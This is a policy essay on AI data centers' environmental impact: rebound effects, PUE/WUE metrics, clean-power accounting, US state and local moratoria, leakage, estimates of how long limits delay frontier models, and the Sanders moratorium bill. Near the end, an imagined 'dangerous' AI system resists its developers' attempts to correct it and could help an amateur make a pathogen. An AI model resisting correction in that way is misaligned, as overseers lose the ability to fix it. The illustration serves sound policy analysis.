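If the price of computing halves, the customer buys twice as much and spends the same amount. If the energy per unit also halves, electricity use doesn't change. In this simple model, the extra computing cancels the saving, as Wiesner and colleagues predict, but doesn't raise electricity use above its original level.

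Energy consumption rises if the price of computing falls faster than the energy used per unit, or if *a* grows because there are more customers or more valuable tasks. Both seem to be happening. Consumption would also rise if a little more computing turned a useless answer into a finished job, because customers would then respond more strongly to lower prices. If returns to computing diminished faster than in this model, efficiency gains would still save some energy.

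Wiesner and colleagues also argue that efficiency gains are running out as hardware approaches physical limits. This is true of cooling, but the 2025 figures suggest that chips and software still had a lot of room to improve.

They name two policies that limit rebound: caps on resource use and taxes that reflect environmental damage. So even if every step of the argument holds, a government could choose a tax instead of a cap. They say a cap ensures sustainability "by definition", because total use can't exceed it. That is true only if the government sets the cap at the right level and computing can't move somewhere without one.

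### Five tests for a green claim

Gujral and colleagues ask when a true statement about efficiency becomes a misleading one about sustainability. They propose five tests.

| Test | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Is the claim about a ratio or a total? | Google gets more computing from each unit of electricity but uses more electricity overall |
| Boundary | What does the claim leave out? | Amazon Web Services highlights savings in cooling and concrete, which cover only part of a data center's life cycle |
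| Reinvestment | What happened to the savings? | Training became more efficient, but developers may have used the savings to run more AI |
| Burden shifting | Did the harm fall, or did it move? | Microsoft reported lower emissions from its operations and purchased energy, while its total emissions rose |
| Governance | Does anything binding turn efficiency into lower totals? | The IEA's lower-demand scenarios include no rule that would cap growth |

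The tests were applied to sustainability reporting by Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Meta and Equinix. Each company failed three tests, and all five failed on governance. The companies promised cleaner growth, but none had promised that its total consumption would level off, so their promises give no reason to expect a plateau.

In 2022 Patterson and colleagues predicted that the carbon footprint of training would "plateau, then shrink". For frontier models it has grown instead. Training Grok 4 emitted roughly 270 times as much carbon as training GPT-3.

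The governance test is harder to defend. It rejects any forecast that has no binding limit behind it. Gujral and colleagues say the studies of the 2010s plateau also fail this test, yet electricity use did stay nearly flat without a worldwide cap. Since the test would have rejected a correct forecast, failing it doesn't show that the next forecast is wrong. Gujral and colleagues could fairly reply that the plateau ended, which is a risk with any trend that nobody enforces.

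Campaigners also want companies to prove that expansion will reduce total harm before governments allow it. This would shift the burden of proof from campaigners, who now have to show that milder measures will fail, to companies, which would have to show that those measures will succeed. Someone who cares more about preventing damage than about losing useful computing could reasonably prefer that rule, but the preference rests on a judgment about which mistake is worse, which efficiency figures can't settle.

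Gujral and colleagues support the rule by claiming that research "thoroughly debunks" the idea of cutting total carbon emissions while continuing to expand. Elsewhere they summarize the same research more cautiously, saying that past reductions have been too partial, local, temporary or slow.

### How a growing site can improve its score

The EU's rules for data centers show how easily efficiency can improve without total use falling. Under the revised Energy Efficiency Directive, operators report PUE and water usage effectiveness (WUE, the liters of water used per kilowatt-hour of computing) to a European database, and the new label will grade both ratios.

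Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026), in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI*, cite average scores in the EU of 1.36 for PUE and 0.58 liters per kilowatt-hour for WUE. Sites above 10 MW averaged a PUE of 1.21. A technical report for the Commission suggested targets of 1.3 for the PUE of new sites and less than 0.4 for WUE. Suppose an average site triples its computing and installs better cooling:

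| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 100 GWh | 300 GWh |
| Cooling and other overheads | 36 GWh | 63 GWh |
| Total energy | 136 GWh | 363 GWh |
| PUE | 1.36 | 1.21 |
| WUE (liters per kWh) | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Total water | 58 million liters | 117 million liters |

The site now meets both suggested targets while using 2.7 times as much energy and twice as much water as before. The ratios improved because its overheads grew more slowly than its computing.

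The ratios can also worsen when a site saves energy. Suppose the original site moves its work onto fewer servers and cuts server consumption from 100 GWh to 70. Some of the cooling runs regardless of server load, so overheads fall only from 36 GWh to 30. Total energy drops from 136 GWh to 100, but PUE worsens from 1.36 to 1.43.

Cooling involves a trade-off between PUE and WUE. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity than some dry cooling methods, so an operator in a hot region can improve its PUE by using more local water. WUE would reflect the extra water use, but not whether the water came from a full river or a shrinking aquifer.

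Onitiu and colleagues make the stronger claim that operators have to keep enlarging and refitting their sites to maintain good scores, which they call the "efficiency paradox". That doesn't follow from how the scores work, since an operator could install better cooling without adding servers. Onitiu and colleagues also acknowledge that no public data show how scores would worsen without further investment. More plausibly, companies expand to sell more computing, and the scores don't discourage this.

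They propose three changes: rules requiring operators to explain the trade-offs behind their scores, minimum standards that account for water stress, and monitoring of rebound and diminishing returns over time. None of these would limit how much energy or water a site uses. Displaying total energy and water use as prominently as the grades would also help, and it would take little extra work because operators must already know their total energy use to calculate PUE.

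### How clean is clean power?

For carbon, efficiency doesn't have to do all the work:

emissions = calculations × energy per calculation × carbon per unit of energy

The IEA expects data centers to use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. At that level of use, their emissions would stay flat only if the carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour fell by about half.

Companies mostly try to achieve this through power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts to buy a project's electricity. A developer with a guaranteed buyer can borrow more easily, so these contracts can help get wind and solar farms built. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google signed almost 30% of all corporate power purchase agreements worldwide in 2020, according to Luccioni and colleagues. But it is hard to prove that a project would not have gone ahead anyway, a test that campaigners call additionality.

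Timing matters as much as additionality. Suppose a site draws a steady 100 MW, and its owner pays for a solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours a day. The farm generates 2,400 MWh a day, as much as the site uses, so the site runs entirely on solar power by a daily or annual count. But the site uses only 800 MWh during those eight hours and takes the other 1,600 MWh from the grid. If gas plants supply that, they emit about 780 tons of carbon dioxide a day.

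Meanwhile, the solar farm sends its surplus 1,600 MWh to other customers. If this replaces gas power, the extra emissions at night and the savings by day roughly cancel out, but if the grid already has plenty of solar power at noon, the surplus saves very little. Matching clean supply to consumption hour by hour, the idea behind Microsoft's goal of carbon-free electricity around the clock, removes this uncertainty. It costs more because the company has to pay for batteries, wind farms or another source that works at night.

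Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have all promised to reach net zero, but emissions at Google and Microsoft have risen. Luccioni and colleagues cite 2024 reports in which Google's emissions were 48% higher than in 2019 and Microsoft's were 29% higher than in 2020. Those figures predate most of the present construction boom. Luccioni and colleagues also cite an analysis suggesting that the real emissions of large companies' data centers could be more than 600% higher than reported. Such a wide gap is possible because accounting rules let companies count renewable power bought elsewhere.

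Microsoft's case shows why buying more clean power would not be enough. Its emissions from operations and purchased energy fell while its total emissions rose. The rest of the total includes emissions from suppliers that make its chips, steel and concrete, and buying clean power for Microsoft's own operations doesn't reduce those.

Clean power also takes longer to build than data centers. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years, while small modular reactors are unlikely to supply much power before the 2030s. Restarting the closed reactor at Three Mile Island will be quicker and will add clean electricity to the grid. Luccioni and colleagues list Pennsylvania's Susquehanna plant alongside it, but Susquehanna never closed, so a data center that buys its output takes clean power from other customers.

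Gas fills much of the gap for now. If the 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants that the IEA expects by 2030 ran at full power all year, they would emit 64 to 116 million tons of carbon dioxide. The lower figure is more than a third of what all data centers emit today. The plants won't run at full power all year, but they can operate for decades. More efficient chips wouldn't necessarily lead to shutdowns, because owners could use the spare power to run more chips.

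Instead of setting a ceiling, a government could address carbon emissions by requiring developers to match their electricity use each hour with new clean power on the same grid, as Beyond Fossil Fuels wants. Developers would then bear the risk that efficiency or clean power falls behind. The rule would restrict growth about as much as a cap while clean power was scarce, but it would allow more growth as companies built more clean power. The binding rules that Gujral and colleagues want include a similar one, which would link expansion to renewable power. Enforcement would be hard because a regulator would have to judge which projects were really new.

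A rule like this would not reduce material waste, and efficiency can increase it. Much of the improvement in energy per calculation comes from new chips, so operators have to replace working hardware to get it. Luccioni and colleagues report that AI processors could last about five years but that companies often replace them sooner, and they cite an estimate that AI will add 1.2 to 5 million tons of electronic waste by 2030. That is modest compared with the 62 million tons the world discarded in 2022 alone. But neither cleaner electricity nor faster chips would reduce this waste, which makes it the strongest reason for milder measures to include more than efficiency and clean power. Longer hardware lifetimes, repair and recycling might still reduce it enough to make a ceiling unnecessary.

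## Whether limits on data centers would slow frontier models

Even if efficiency and clean power aren't enough, a limit on data centers is worth having only if it prevents environmental harm. Most current limits apply to buildings in one state, county or town. They can keep a data center away from a river or neighborhood, but they probably delay frontier models by only hours or days, because developers can build elsewhere and choose what to run on the chips they already have. A national halt could delay frontier models by months.

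### New York's pause

On 4 June 2026 the New York legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would stop state permits for a year for new data centers of 20 MW or more. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it, and on 14 July she instead issued Executive Order 62, which took effect at once and has a higher threshold of 50 MW.

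Under the order, the Department of Environmental Conservation must set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a data center above the threshold, unless it had already judged the application complete. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Local governments can still grant their own permits. The bill would have exempted projects already under construction, but the order does not, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Construction could therefore stall at a half-built site that still needs a new state permit.

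New York's order pausing data center construction has no fixed end date, though many accounts call it a one-year moratorium. *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026) explains that the pause ends when the Department of Public Service submits a final environmental impact statement and findings, which are due within 12 months. If the department misses that deadline, the pause continues.

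New York's order on giant data centers could achieve all its aims without delaying any AI models. The study will cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, but it won't consider how capable AI models should become. Randolph (2026), in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*, reports that Jonathan Koomey, who studied the efficiency gains of the 2010s, takes for granted that "We need some data centers" and sees the main question as where to put them.

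### Texas, the towns and the ballot

Texas matters more to AI developers because many of them go there when other states turn them away. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit every data center project waiting for a grid connection and to approve no more until the audit was done. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that the state had 474 GW of requests for new power, about 90% of them from data centers. That is about 14 times the power capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. Most of those projects will never be built, so the size of a blocked queue is a very poor measure of how much computing a pause prevents.

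*Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, published that same month in the economics newsletter Noahpinion, argued that bans in a few Democratic states hardly mattered to AI while Texas stayed open, and that the Texas pause changed this. According to Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on building data centers.

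Local limits are far more numerous but easier to overturn. Good Jobs First, which tracks business subsidies, counted 54 local moratoria that had passed, according to the newsletter Debate Arguments. Hill County became the first Texas county to adopt one. A developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties have no zoning power, and the commissioners repealed the moratorium within weeks. The developer dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Another developer is suing Chatham County, North Carolina, over a planned 750 MW site on which it says it has spent more than $11 million. The site's power draw would equal 2.5% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, so a county can occasionally block something large.

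On 3 November voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that 77% of voters opposed development and that citizens had initiated more than half the measures. The article also says that voters in every place but one either banned data centers or halted all planned ones, which overstates the results. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks them down:

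| Outcome for the 40 measures | Number |
|---|---|
| Full bans approved | 5 |
| Partial bans approved, including bans on large sites only | 12 |
| Six-month moratoria approved, all in Maine | 3 |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees approved | 5 |
| Rezoning, land-use or negotiating terms for data centers rejected | 6 |
| Non-binding votes against data centers | 9 |

Half of the measures ban or pause data center construction. Eleven of the 17 bans are in Ohio towns, and a developer can often build in another town nearby.

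### Where the computing goes instead

The simplest way around a local limit is to build elsewhere. Masley says large AI companies mostly don't fight local opposition because other counties are competing for the same project. Training sites are especially easy to move because they need a lot of power and land but don't have to be near users. Masley estimates that frontier training happens at about a dozen campuses and knows of no local ban that has stopped one. But Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, expects developers who move to end up in less suitable places and wait longer for electricity, which would make AI more expensive.

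*Resolved*, from the newsletter Debate Arguments, points out that companies could easily get around a ban on new sites by expanding existing campuses, where most near-term growth happens anyway. New York's order prevents this by also covering expansions. But an owner who replaces old chips with more efficient ones can still do more computing without expanding the site or drawing more power.

Developers could also avoid the limits by building smaller data centers. Davis Polk advises them to consider whether they could bring a project below New York's 50 MW threshold. The order counts adjoining sites as one, so splitting a campus in two wouldn't work, but building two sites in different towns might. In about nine months, a site drawing a steady 49 MW would use as much energy as went into training Grok 4. Frontier runs have grown since then, but developers can spread a run across several sites.

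Developers can get around a limit on grid connections by generating power on site. The Texas pause stops new grid connections but doesn't affect operating data centers, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. A developer with its own gas plant may not need a connection. Regulators know about this option, since the audit covers how far each project relies on the grid. But a rule that pushes developers toward private gas plants could worsen local air quality, as xAI's turbines did in Memphis.

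The last option requires no construction, because a developer can move chips from serving customers to training. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. A developer with that split could lose 10% of its compute and keep the same amount for research by cutting inference by a fifth. Customers would get slower answers, higher prices or tighter usage limits, but the next model would arrive on schedule. Masley thinks limits on new data centers would likely have this result, and he considers it bad because models would keep improving while the public had less chance to see what they can do.

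*The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) predicts that a compute shortage would let developers spend less on training and more on inference, which brings in the revenue. It argues that existing models are good enough for nearly all business uses, and that developers train bigger ones mainly because they fear falling behind. If compute becomes scarce and expensive for everyone, a rival is less likely to pull ahead, so developers are under less pressure to train bigger models. As evidence that customers don't need the best model, the paper reports that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and most expensive model, has leveled off at about 11% of revenue from the company's tools.

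In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have put at least as much into research as into inference, which suggests that they would protect training first under a limit. But investors have since started to doubt that AI revenue will cover the cost of construction, and a developer short of cash has a stronger reason to serve paying customers. A limit that applies only in some places wouldn't assure developers that their rivals had slowed down, so the truce that MacCarthy and Klaus hope for seems more likely under a national or international limit.

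### Singapore and Dublin

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they were using a growing share of its electricity and land. It reopened in 2022 under strict conditions, and in 2023 it chose four proposals totaling about 80 MW. Meanwhile, developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which grew from a minor data center market into one of Southeast Asia's largest. Cheaper land and power would have attracted some of them anyway. Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from gas, while Malaysia burns a lot of coal, so computing that moved to Johor probably caused higher emissions than it would have in Singapore.

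Ireland's grid operator has in effect refused new data center connections around Dublin since about 2022, and expected to keep doing so until 2028. Data centers still grew, from 14% of the country's metered electricity in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, largely because companies that already had contracts kept filling their sites. Some developers that could not get a grid connection applied to the gas network to generate their own power. Ireland's total emissions from electricity fell over the same years because of wind and imports, so the national figures don't show the separate effect of the restriction.

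The Singapore and Dublin cases are evidence about data center construction, but they give little guidance on frontier models because neither place was a center for training them. Singapore's pause had ended before ChatGPT existed. Dublin does show that a limit on new connections takes effect slowly. The same lag applies in the United States. In *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*, Rike and Buchanan (2026) expect a huge amount of new capacity to open in 2027 whatever the new governors do, and think only the build-out from 2028 onward is in doubt.

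### When leakage raises emissions

Whether moving a data center raises or lowers emissions depends on how much of the computing moves and how dirty the electricity is at each end. Emissions rise if

share that moves × carbon intensity at the new site > carbon intensity at the old site

Suppose a state blocks a data center that would have drawn a steady 100 MW from a grid like the one that supplied Olmo 3, which emits 0.332 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The data center would have emitted about 291,000 tons a year. If the developer builds it elsewhere and runs it on gas, at 0.49 kg per kilowatt-hour, it emits about 429,000 tons, or 48% more. Emissions fall if higher costs lead the developer to build less than 68% of the original capacity (0.332 ÷ 0.49). A limit can also cut emissions when every server moves, as long as the new location has cleaner power.

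New York caps carbon emissions through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which changes this calculation. Other emitters under the cap would have to offset most of the emissions from a new data center in New York, but no one would have to offset them if the developer built in a state without a cap. New York's pause could therefore raise total emissions even if the other state's grid were no dirtier than New York's.

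Moving a data center away from a shrinking aquifer or a crowded neighborhood can still help the people who live there, regardless of its effect on carbon emissions. A town that blocks a data center to protect its wells may succeed in protecting them.

### How long a delay?

Suppose the world's AI compute grows by a factor *g* each year, so that after *t* years it is *g*^*t* times today's level. A limit that removes a share *s* leaves (1 − *s*) × *g*^*t*. Developers then reach any given amount of compute later than they would have, by

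delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it keeps growing at that rate, losing 0.1% of it would delay developers by about 8 hours, and losing 10% would delay them by about 35 days. These delays don't grow over time. If a limit permanently removed 10% of all AI compute, developers would be about 35 days behind after one year and still about 35 days behind after ten.

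Estimating *s* is harder. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned data center capacity is in states that back a pause, and another that local resistance threatens about half of planned US AI capacity. Neither figure is *s*, because existing sites would keep running and other countries would keep building. If compute triples in a year, two-thirds of the year-end total is new. If the United States would host three-quarters of that new compute, blocking 41% of the American share would remove 2/3 × 3/4 × 41%, or about 20%, of the world's total.

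The table assumes that every limit, whatever its size, lasts long enough to block a year's worth of openings and that no computing moves elsewhere. For New York, it also assumes that the pause keeps 100 MW of AI data centers from opening in a year when the world has 60 GW.

| Limit | Share of world AI compute removed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| New York alone | 0.17% | 13 hours |
| All the states that back a pause | 20% | 2.5 months |
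| The whole United States | 50% | 7.6 months |
| The whole world | 67% | 1 year |

These are rough upper estimates of the delay in total compute, and the delay to frontier models could be quite different.

If limits on data centers reduce the supply of compute, the leading developers can outbid smaller companies for what remains, so the world could lose 20% of its AI compute while frontier developers lose almost none. Blocking a site also removes compute only if its chips can't be used elsewhere. If a shortage of memory chips is limiting construction, a ban on one site just sends scarce hardware to another, but if power is the bottleneck, the chips may sit in a warehouse. Nor does a limit reduce compute if it blocks a site that investors would have abandoned anyway. MacCarthy and Klaus quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who suggests that the backlash might save companies "from themselves" by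 stopping them from building far more than they can use.

The formula also leaves out improvements in algorithms. If better algorithms tripled what developers could do with each unit of compute every year, on top of the tripling in compute itself, a 10% loss of compute would delay capabilities by about 17 days instead of 35. But developers test new algorithms by running experiments, so a shortage of compute would slow these improvements too.

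The formula assumes that *g* stays the same, but the delay could be much longer if a wave of bans slowed growth by frightening investors or making power too hard to get. If growth fell from 3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, developers would lose about two more months every year. A lasting fall in the growth rate would eventually cause more delay than any one-time loss in the table, and it is the most likely way for a patchwork of state and local limits to seriously affect frontier models.

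### Two published estimates

According to Masley, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban in a single state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere, which Masley considers unrealistic, so the delay could be even shorter. Masley doesn't include the calculation. With *g* = 3, this delay corresponds to losing about 0.06% to 0.13% of the world's AI compute, or roughly twice that if Narayanan also allowed for better algorithms.

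Narayanan's figure seems plausible for New York and most other states, but it seems much too low for Texas or Virginia, where a ban could remove several percent of the world's AI compute if none of it moved elsewhere. A 5% loss would cause a delay of 17 days. Bans in 20 states could therefore add up to far more than 20 times Narayanan's figure if they included the states with the most compute.

The other estimate concerns a delay that Anthropic chose itself. In November 2026 the company announced that it would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimates that this would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. By this estimate, delaying one leading developer's training delays the field by only about a twentieth as long.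 Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its rivals haven't stopped training.

By the formula, the world would lose 2 to 3 days if 0.6% to 0.9% of its AI compute disappeared. The comparison is loose because the AI Futures Project was forecasting capabilities, while the formula measures compute. But if six weeks without pretraining at a leading developer causes a delay of only a few days, a permit delay at a site that may never train a frontier model seems unlikely to cause a much longer one.

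### Local, national and international limits

A national halt would remove the easiest ways to avoid a limit, since a developer could no longer move from New York to Ohio. Its effectiveness would depend on whether it covered upgrades as well as new buildings. According to Debate Arguments, the federal bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders covers both and includes export controls to stop the chips from going abroad. Without such controls, developers could rent capacity in other countries, though moving that much computing would take years because those countries also need power plants, transformers and skilled builders.

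An international halt would leave data centers nowhere to move, but it would need agreement from governments competing for the same investment. A commenter in *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that for someone worried about global risks from AI, any ban that isn't nearly worldwide is either neutral or harmful, because data centers move beyond the reach of the laws that governed them. This claim is too strong with respect to speed, since a national halt in the country with the most AI compute would probably delay developers by months. But it is a fair objection to a county moratorium as a way to slow AI.

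Even a worldwide halt on data center construction would leave room for larger training runs. Final training runs at the five leading labs used roughly 2% to 5% of the world's AI compute in 2025, while inference at the same labs used about 20%. If the labs moved half of their inference chips to final runs, those runs could be three to six times as large. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so this would cover about a year of growth. The labs could choose to do this, but they would serve fewer customers and lose a lot of revenue.

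### A cap on the training run itself

A direct cap on training compute would remove that choice. If governments forbade any run larger than today's largest, the largest runs would be a fifth of their size on the present trend after one year and a twenty-fifth after two, and the delay would keep growing for as long as the cap lasted. Developers couldn't avoid the cap by moving to another state or replacing old chips. They could still make progress by improving their algorithms, training models to reason better, and running more agents for longer.

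Enforcing such a cap would be harder, because calculations can only be counted from a company's records or from the chips. To solve this, Krueger, an AI researcher who wants an indefinite international pause, proposes that manufacturers stop making chips that can train models and instead make "inference-only" chips that run only approved models. Krueger and 26 co-authors estimate that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead wants a legal "speed limit" on using AI to build the next AI (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Like a compute cap, that rule would restrict how developers use their computers without limiting the number of data centers.

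Limits on data centers could even make a compute cap harder to enforce. Masley points out that frontier training now happens on a few enormous campuses that give off a lot of heat, which makes them easy to find. A rule that exempts data centers under 50 MW gives developers a reason to spread their chips across many smaller sites.

A cap on final training runs would cut only a small share of data centers' electricity use. A strict national halt on data center construction would do much more to hold down electricity and water use, even if the leading developers kept enough chips to train their next models on time.

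## How the environmental case relates to calls for a safety pause

People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe also want to slow the development of frontier models, and some of them now support the same laws as environmental campaigners. Their reasons differ so much that a law could fully satisfy one group while doing almost nothing for the other.

### The split of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the wording. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they didn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs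 and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper in which Gebru, Bender and colleagues had asked researchers to back off from ever larger language models. They did not welcome the support. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they agreed with a few of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the distant future, for drawing attention to imaginary digital minds and away from harm that companies were already doing. According to ForkLog, a technology news site, Gebru complained that the letter cited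 their paper for nearly the opposite of its argument. In the paper, they had warned that claims of "human-competitive intelligence" were themselves one of the biggest harms.

In their reply to the call for a six-month pause, Gebru and colleagues listed several harms: the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They didn't mention energy, carbon or water, which had been prominent in the 2021 paper. The two sides disagreed about whether AI is dangerous because it is capable or because people overrate it, and said little about the environment. Both disliked the race to build bigger models, but Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to document their training data and answer for what their products do, which a pause would not have achieved.

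Some critics of the pause letter dismissed powerful AI as imaginary. That view has held up poorly, since AI agents have now solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. The critics also complained that the letter ignored present harm, an objection that doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

### Safety campaigners who cite the environment

Some safety groups have since adopted the environmental argument. PauseAI campaigns for an international halt to training the most powerful models, and its *Environmental impact of AI* urges supporters to talk with climate activists and organize joint protests at data centers. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that warns about threats to human survival, signed *Within Bounds*, whose demands concern energy, water and land.

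PauseAI's figures are unreliable, with one understating AI's electricity use and another overstating data center emissions. PauseAI claims that training one model can use more electricity than 100 American homes use in a year. That was about right for GPT-3, but training Grok 4 used enough electricity to supply roughly 30,000 homes for a year. PauseAI also claims that data centers emit "billions of tons of carbon dioxide". All the world's data centers, including those not used for AI, emit around 175 million tons a year, and at that rate they would take nearly six years to emit one billion.

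PauseAI's main argument, which doesn't rely on those numbers, compares AI with cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency also used a lot of electricity but produced little apart from an alternative kind of money, while AI can automate the production of other things. Companies could use the profits to build more chip factories and data centers, train better models and automate more work, which would bring in more profit to reinvest. Each round would involve more mining and manufacturing.

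If this is right, a model's capability is an environmental problem in itself. A model trained entirely on solar power could still speed up an economy that mines more, burns more fuel and dumps more waste each year. This is the closest link between the environmental and safety cases, because it gives environmentalists a reason to care about how capable a model is as well as how much power it draws. But faster automation could also make solar panels and batteries cheaper, and PauseAI doesn't estimate which effect would be larger.

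### A bill with both sets of reasons

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026, S. 4214, that combines environmental and AI safety concerns. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, in June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Both bills were still in committee at the end of August (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026), and neither has much chance of passing in this Congress. According to Mother Jones (2026), most of the state moratorium bills address data centers' effects on the environment and local communities, while Sanders's bill also addresses AI safety as a whole.

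Only one of the 16 findings that open the Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), concerns electricity or land. It describes a Meta data center in Louisiana that is the size of Manhattan and will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. None of the findings mentions climate, water or pollution. Six quote or describe business leaders who expect AI or robots to replace workers. Another quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. The rest include a long extract from the 2023 pause letter.

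Sanders has emphasized different reasons for a data center moratorium in public. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he began with land, water and electricity costs before saying that these were not the only concerns. A month later, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, his office described the bill as a pause in AI development to keep humanity safe.

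Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, criticizes the bill in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Purser thinks the order of Sanders's public arguments shows that the real motive is ordinary opposition to local construction. When a reader objected that the bill's findings start with catastrophic risk, Purser replied in Asterisk that the public message was more revealing. That message may well show how Sanders hopes to win support, but courts and agencies would have to apply the bill's text.

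Under the bill, a site is an AI data center if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware directly with liquid. Purser objects that ordinary cloud and business data centers can meet this second definition.

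Neither definition fits the environmental worry very well. A 100 MW site full of older, air-cooled servers would be exempt if it didn't run AI at scale, though it would use as much electricity as an AI site of the same size. Closed-loop liquid cooling can use almost no water, so the liquid-cooling test identifies sites with powerful chips rather than sites that use a lot of water. Powerful chips are the right thing to look for if the worry is dangerous models.

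Construction and upgrades would have to stop, even at half-finished sites, until Congress passed laws to ensure three things:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they don't threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them.
- Each new or upgraded AI data center doesn't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. It also has the consent of the communities it affects, takes no subsidies and creates union jobs.

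Congress would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Environmental protection is therefore only one of many conditions, and a company that fully met it still couldn't build. Construction would remain banned even if AI were proven safe, as long as new sites burned gas. The text sets no deadline and no method for measuring environmental harm. Under a strict reading, even a solar-powered site would fail, because mining the metals for its servers harms the environment.

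The safety provisions also have a gap. Federal officials would review products before release, but a developer might never have to submit a dangerous model that it used only internally. Developers could also keep training larger models on their existing chips during the halt.

The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. Most of the required items are environmental, including water, energy, greenhouse gases, air quality at the fence line, wastewater, cooling chemicals and noise. None covers which models a site trains or how much compute it uses. So although the findings are mostly about jobs and catastrophe, the data would mostly help environmental regulators. The reports would fill many of the gaps in what companies disclose. They would also provide a way to learn more while construction is halted,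 which the December 2025 letter to Congress lacked.

The export controls are meant to address the worry about leakage. American companies could not ship chips or computers for AI data centers to any country that lacks laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium. Those laws cover union labor, subsidies and the sharing of AI's wealth as well as safety, so nearly every country would fail the test, including the United States on the day the bill took effect. Purser argues that America's influence over the chip supply is slowly shrinking and that Congress should use it to pursue international safety agreements rather than to press other governments to copy American labor policy.

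That criticism is fair if the bill is a safety measure. For a climate campaigner, a ban that covers nearly the whole world is useful because it leaves developers few places to move to. The AI Now Institute lists the bill as a strong example of a federal moratorium, though it wants a moratorium to give states and utility commissions time to write rules.

### Four imagined systems

Four imagined AI systems, each needing a new data center, show where the environmental case and the case for a safety pause agree. Two are clean, with data centers that run on new wind and solar power with batteries and recirculate their cooling water. The other two are polluting, with data centers that run on gas turbines beside a neighborhood and drain a shrinking aquifer. In each pair, one system is safe and adds effects to people's videos. The other is dangerous because it could help an amateur make a deadly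 pathogen and resists its developers' attempts to correct it. Both cases count against the polluting, dangerous system, and neither counts against the clean, safe one.

| System | Environmental case | Safety case | Sanders's bill during the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and safe | Little to object to except mining and waste | No objection | Blocks the site |
| Clean and dangerous | Little to object to except mining and waste | Stop it | Blocks the site but allows training on existing chips |
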